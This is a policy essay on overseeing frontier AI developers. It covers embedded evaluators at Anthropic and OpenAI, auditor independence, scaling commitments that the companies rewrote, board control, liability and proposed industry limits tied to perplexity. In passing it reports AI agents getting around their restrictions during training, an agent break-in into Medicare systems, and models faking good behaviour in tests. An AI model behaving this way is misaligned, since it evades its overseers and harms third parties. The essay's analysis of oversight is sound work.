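Embedded evaluators have an advantage over the usual outside testers, who get a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone. Apollo Research would gain from such work because it is an evaluator, but OpenAI's own account of the incident supports the paper's argument.

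Anthropic began first, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

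METR had already shown it would contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research and said this part didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk.

In November, METR reviewed the August report in which Anthropic had found no need to pause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had an interest in finding that they hadn't, and METR, an outsider that had seen private data, disagreed publicly.

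Readers couldn't check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic redacted that evidence, though METR could share its main conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

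His reason is plausible, though it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. The redactions are tolerable because METR had seen the evidence and could say when a conclusion depended on it. The public has to trust METR more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but it doesn't have to take Anthropic's word. McCandlish said that this study began before the company's pledge on embedded evaluators and is separate from it, so the study can't show how well the new arrangement works.

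Altman promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. It will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

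Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

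OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. But an employee with a serious worry may not want her employer to know about it. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring might have told an embedded assessor too. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have learned of the approach before the assessor heard much, unless those employees were on the list.

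METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, looking for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but doesn't keep Altman's promise.

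### Who hires the assessors?

AI companies still choose their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial, but some auditors now decline payment. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, and Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for the pilot.

Refusing the fee removes only part of the problem, because an assessor can also want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. If Transluce publishes a harsh report this winter, OpenAI could offer it less access next year. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its report for this reason, and publishing its terms has made it easier to check. But OpenAI has the same kind of leverage over Transluce that a plant owner in Gujarat had over his auditor.

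Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

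Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, hardly depended on Enron either. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing. But the money mattered a great deal to the office and the partners who handled the account. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

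The obvious way to apply Gujarat's lesson would be to make every frontier developer pay into a common fund, run by a regulator or another body that the developers don't control. That body would choose the assessors and sometimes send a second team to repeat part of an assessment. Assigning assessors at random would work less well than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can do this work and each would soon be assessing the same companies again. It would still stop a company from dropping an assessor whose report it disliked.

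Requiring audits by law wouldn't be enough, since Gujarat already did so when auditors were reporting 7% instead of 59%. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers, and its value will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months, with public results and penalties. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models.

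Even a perfectly independent assessor can't make a company stop. METR can publish its findings, and public criticism may embarrass a company into acting. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. This committee can delay a release, but the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its directors have something to lose by stopping.

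### Leaks, and companies that stop looking

Companies mainly object that outsiders could leak secrets. If a rival or a foreign spy learned how to train a more capable model, the race might speed up, so this is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting assessors and requiring them to work on site, on company devices. Six people from METR are also few compared with Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, though most of those employees presumably can't see everything METR can.

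A company that vets assessors for security can also use the vetting to exclude its critics. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Requiring a company to give its reasons to an outside body would make it harder to reject an assessor merely for being tough.

Disclosure rules may also lead companies to look for fewer problems, an effect the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose a test costs a company 2 units and is equally likely to produce a good result, which would add 10 in sales, or a bad one, which would lose it 10 in sales if customers heard about it. If the company can keep bad results quiet, it gains 3 on average by testing, so it runs the test. If it has to publish every result, the possible gain and loss cancel out and testing leaves it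 2 worse off on average, so it doesn't.

The example assumes that customers don't hold a company's silence against it and that the company gains nothing by fixing what it finds. A developer does have strong reasons to find a fault before it causes a disaster, but the concern is realistic for minor incidents that nobody else would notice. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because it searched billions of old runs, and a prime minister rebuked the company as a result.

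A rule could require developers to check the records of every agent that could have reached the internet, and to report what they find. An embedded evaluator could confirm that they had checked, so that a company would gain nothing by choosing not to look.

Another way is to make honest reports less risky for the people who file them, as American aviation does. Since 1976 pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, pays for the system but doesn't run it. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the agency generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

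A similar rule could waive fines for AI companies that discover an incident themselves and report it within days, unless they had ignored warnings from their own staff about the fault. OpenAI would have qualified for this waiver over the Medicare break-in if it had written to Australia in mid-August.

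## Can leaders be bound before the warning comes?

Independent assessors can report that a model is dangerous, but the company's leaders still decide what to do about it, and by then they know how much they would lose by stopping. They could instead make an advance commitment that specifies, before there is a result to argue about, which test to run, what result counts as too dangerous, and what the company will do if a model gets that result.

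A leader who sets a threshold before the test has no decision to justify yet, so the rule is harder to bend in the leader's favor. Konow's participants, by contrast, seem to have taken the money first and found a principle to justify it afterwards.

A leader who agrees to a threshold before the warning comes doesn't know whom it will hurt. Suppose three equal companies would each lose 20 units in a catastrophe, and a test will eventually show that one of them has built a dangerous model. If that company halts, it loses 1 unit and the risk of catastrophe falls by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 units to each of the three. Before the test, each company has a one in three chance of being the one that must halt. Under a rule requiring the halt, each therefore expects to lose 0.33 units from halting and gain 0.4 from the lower risk, so all three should agree to the rule.

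After the test, the company with the dangerous model would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.4 by keeping its commitment, so it would prefer to break it. An advance commitment therefore works only if something stops that company from backing out.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures hadn't kept up. The policy mentioned loosening this promise only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

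Version 3.0, from February 2026, has a much wider exception. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It also argued that its tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

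These are respectable reasons, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it was far smaller and had much less to lose by pausing. The new wording also gives its leaders another belief to rationalise. The promise originally depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate for its models, but it now also depends on what the company believes about its lead. It lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

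Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had created this problem themselves. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. A law would at least have addressed Anthropic's main objection, because its American rivals would have had to stop too.

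Anthropic had also revised a smaller commitment in May 2025. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both revisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic still held back Mythos and delayed its next model in 2026 without a firm promise to do so. But if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, the promise is mostly a prediction of what the company will do.

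Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. If every developer adopted such an exception, a release by the least careful one could lead the others to loosen their standards.

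The framework did slow OpenAI down in August 2026, when the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. But 11 days after announcing this, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. That is a good reason for a rewrite, but the timing meant that OpenAI would choose new standards while knowing what its best model could do.

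An older OpenAI commitment is even easier to escape. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the company's charter, which says OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets that description, and few companies would judge a rival so favorably when it is about to beat them.

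In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case come before each frontier training run. The decision would then come when the company has spent less and has no finished model waiting for release. The safety case would also cover dangers that arise during training, which is when OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions. However, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the safety case would have to rely on smaller models and forecasts of what the new one will do. A company that wants to start training can probably produce a reassuring forecast, unless someone else has to accept it.

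### Who can overrule a chief executive?

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, few boards have been better placed to put safety ahead of money. The non-profit controlled the company, its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and the outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman owned no shares.

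Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board also explained itself very poorly. If it had published an alarming test result, more of the staff might have supported it. But the legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little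 control if the staff can follow him to a new employer and continue the work.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic also uses, and ended the cap on what investors could earn. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Before the change could go ahead, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It promised them that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. That promise is harder to rewrite than a policy on a website, but to enforce it an attorney general would have to show that the directors had considered shareholders' returns.

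Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, but it can't order a halt. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to replace directors, who would have to overrule or dismiss him.

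The trustees would also need to understand the evidence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four of them: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. Thezvi describes the trust as good at general governance but not as an AI safety body. The trustees could ask outside assessors for help, and their lack of AI careers makes them more independent as well as less expert.

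Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the stock market listing, when they received the single share that gives them their majority. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say have given up some of their personal stake. Even so, if the trust moved against Amodei, Anthropic's staff could back him, as OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman in 2023.

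The founders' share lasts until the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg also explains that if most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A split among the founders could therefore let outside investors decide who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control.

The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders must simply trust the founders to do the right thing. That arrangement protects a leader who wants to continue after a warning as much as one who wants to halt.

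Control also doesn't protect the founders from a fall in the share price. Each holds roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a 10% fall from the first day's closing price would cost each of them about $2.3 billion on paper. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares. After giving them away, a founder would personally lose less than $500 million from the same fall, although she might still care about the charities' money.

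### Making danger expensive

Other proposals leave the decision with the leaders but change what they stand to lose. The leader in the earlier example kept going because a catastrophe would be only 20 times as bad for her as a halt. If legal liability made it more than 50 times as bad, she would stop.

However, a company can't pay out more than it has. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, almost six times what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day on the market. A company that expects to go bankrupt either way has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster of that size than one a sixth as bad, and no one could sue over a disaster that killed everyone.

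The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company imposed on everyone else. If the chance of a $10 trillion disaster had been 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would be $10 billion. The company would pay while it still had the money and there was still time to change course. But if the chance had been 1 in a million, the extra damages would be $10 million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Damages on this scale would also give companies a strong reason not to look for small incidents.

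In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. That document could support lawsuits, since a court could compare what a company did with the dangers it had already described.

Insurers could enforce safety standards in advance, because they lose money if something goes wrong and gain nothing from a launch. American nuclear power has a version of this. By law, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of every reactor must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor, so each owner has a reason to care how carefully the others operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspectorate, whose ratings influence what plants pay for insurance.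 But the same law caps the industry's total liability, which protects owners from the full cost of the worst accidents.

AI would be harder to insure because insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. Charging every developer the same premium could also make them less careful, since reckless developers would pay no more than careful ones.

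Banks provide some evidence on whether leaders take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The protection applied only to couples who married after the law passed, so some bankers had more to lose than others if their bank failed.

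Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. They were also more likely to keep renewing bad loans, which let managers avoid admitting that the money was gone, much as a leader might explain away a failed test. These were small local banks, but the study is decent evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful.

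The financial crisis of 2008 is less encouraging. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks did no better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests had been closely aligned with shareholders'. The executives generally hadn't sold their shares beforehand, and they lost fortunes. Many apparently believed their banks were safe, and a larger penalty doesn't help much if the person facing it thinks it will never apply. But the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers could afford to lose what they still held. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that these executives had taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

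After the financial crisis, regulators made banks delay part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and reclaim money in cases of misconduct. There is less evidence that these rules work. A theoretical analysis by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) found that moderate delays can make managers more careful but very long ones backfire. Even a legal commitment can weaken when it puts a country at a disadvantage. In 2025 British regulators roughly halved the delay for the most senior bankers, to four years, partly to make London more competitive.

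Anthropic now trades on Nasdaq, so if it pays executives bonuses based on accounts that turn out to be wrong, it must reclaim the excess, even if nobody was at fault. No similar rule covers wrong claims about safety, but a company could write one that made leaders forfeit a tenth of their shares for concealing a warning sign. For one of Anthropic's founders, that would be $2.3 billion. The penalty would also give a leader who had already concealed something another reason to keep it hidden, so it should be much smaller for people who come forward.

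It might be more useful to pay cash instead of shares to the staff who decide whether a model has passed its tests, so that a halt wouldn't make them poorer. This would be cheap because there are few of them, but they would still feel pressure to please their colleagues and chief executive.

### Limits for everyone

Most of these devices fail because a company bound by them may lose to one that isn't. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" likewise asked the government to act and didn't promise to slow anything themselves.

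Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signers, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

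On November 22 Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, which they wouldn't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would rest partly on a measurement called perplexity. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

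(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

One advantage of using the measurement as a tripwire is that developers can track it during training. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a strange action was sabotage or a mistake, and it is probably harder for a model to fake than good behaviour in a test. But a model can get a low score because it has seen the test text before. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

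Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one possible milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the plan leaves open how to measure the milestone, who would verify it and whether rivals would agree.

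Developers also now know whom a limit would hurt. If the limit is just beyond the best existing model, the leading company knows it will have to stop first while the others catch up. A limit far beyond every current model would be easier to agree on, but it would allow more danger before anyone had to stop.

Altman endorsed the proposal, but he had backed a similar one before. In May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a collective agreement to limit how quickly AI capabilities grow, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported. Three and a half years later, the idea still didn't specify a number for the limit. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reports. OpenAI could sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones. Still, a company risks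 much less by supporting a limit that doesn't exist than by supporting one that a legislature is about to pass.

An agreement between companies might also be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a promise to hold back better models could look like a cartel. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering was unsafe. Felstead notes that fear of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on what the law allowed. That year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines that had described when cooperation between competitors could benefit consumers.

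Felstead suggests that Congress could protect safety agreements from antitrust law, as it has protected some joint research and information sharing, or that regulators could issue new guidance. If the government set the limit itself, companies wouldn't need an agreement. Until one of these things happens, antitrust law is an obstacle to safety agreements, and companies that don't want one can also use it as an excuse.

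Somebody has to check that companies obey the limit, whoever sets it. Inside the United States, embedded evaluators could measure each new model. Checking a foreign rival is much harder. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that experts at the think tank RAND noted that countries had struggled to track their adversaries' progress on nuclear weapons, and that AI software would be harder still to track.

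Inspectors might have more success with chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* describes a 2024 proposal for a global registry that gives every AI chip its own identifier. A registry could help inspectors find secret training runs, but it could also leak commercial secrets, and it might miss dangerous models that need few chips. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in which companies disclose everything except their models' weights, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

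Neither government has accepted this. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If he means that China would refuse even a deal that both sides could verify, nobody has tested the claim. The Democrats' victories in the November midterms made new American rules more likely, but Trump still opposed broad restrictions.

### The case against tying leaders' hands

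A threshold written early may be wrong. In 2023 governments began to identify dangerous models by how much computing went into training them. From late 2024 developers also improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that extra computing. By August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests of its internal models could no longer detect improvements. A commitment based on such tests would have served no purpose, even if the company had kept it. A threshold can also be too strict and make patients wait longer for a medicine that AI could have helped to find.

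Leaders therefore need some way to revise their commitments. Under the US Constitution, members of Congress set their own pay, but a change takes effect only after the next election. A company could likewise revise a threshold at any time but apply the new version only to models it hadn't started training. OpenAI could then have updated its 2023 framework without choosing the standard for Astra. If the old threshold turned out to be absurd, an outside body could grant an exception.

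Pachocki has made a good argument against one company stopping alone. In a passage from his September essay quoted by Willison (2026), he says the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. If the careful companies halt, the most capable attackers may face weaker defenders. Pachocki adds that this mustn't become "an excuse for recklessness", and the argument doesn't justify training every kind of model. A company could keep improving the monitoring of its existing systems while delaying a more powerful successor.

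A company could also promise to halt if its main rivals do the same and let outsiders check. This avoids the danger of stopping alone. If the rivals accept, it also shows whether a leader who blames them would stop when they do. Until then, she gives up nothing, so the promise is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic's promise to slow down only with the industry would be more useful if it named the rivals, the limit and the proof it would accept.

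Rules can protect the companies that helped write them. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which a newcomer may find harder to afford. If passing a milestone requires a monitoring tool that only two companies have, every other company has to wait. A government that controls the supply of chips could also use it to favour companies it is friendly with. An agreement would be fairer if a body independent of the signatories set the limits and any company that passed a milestone had to share the safety tools it used.
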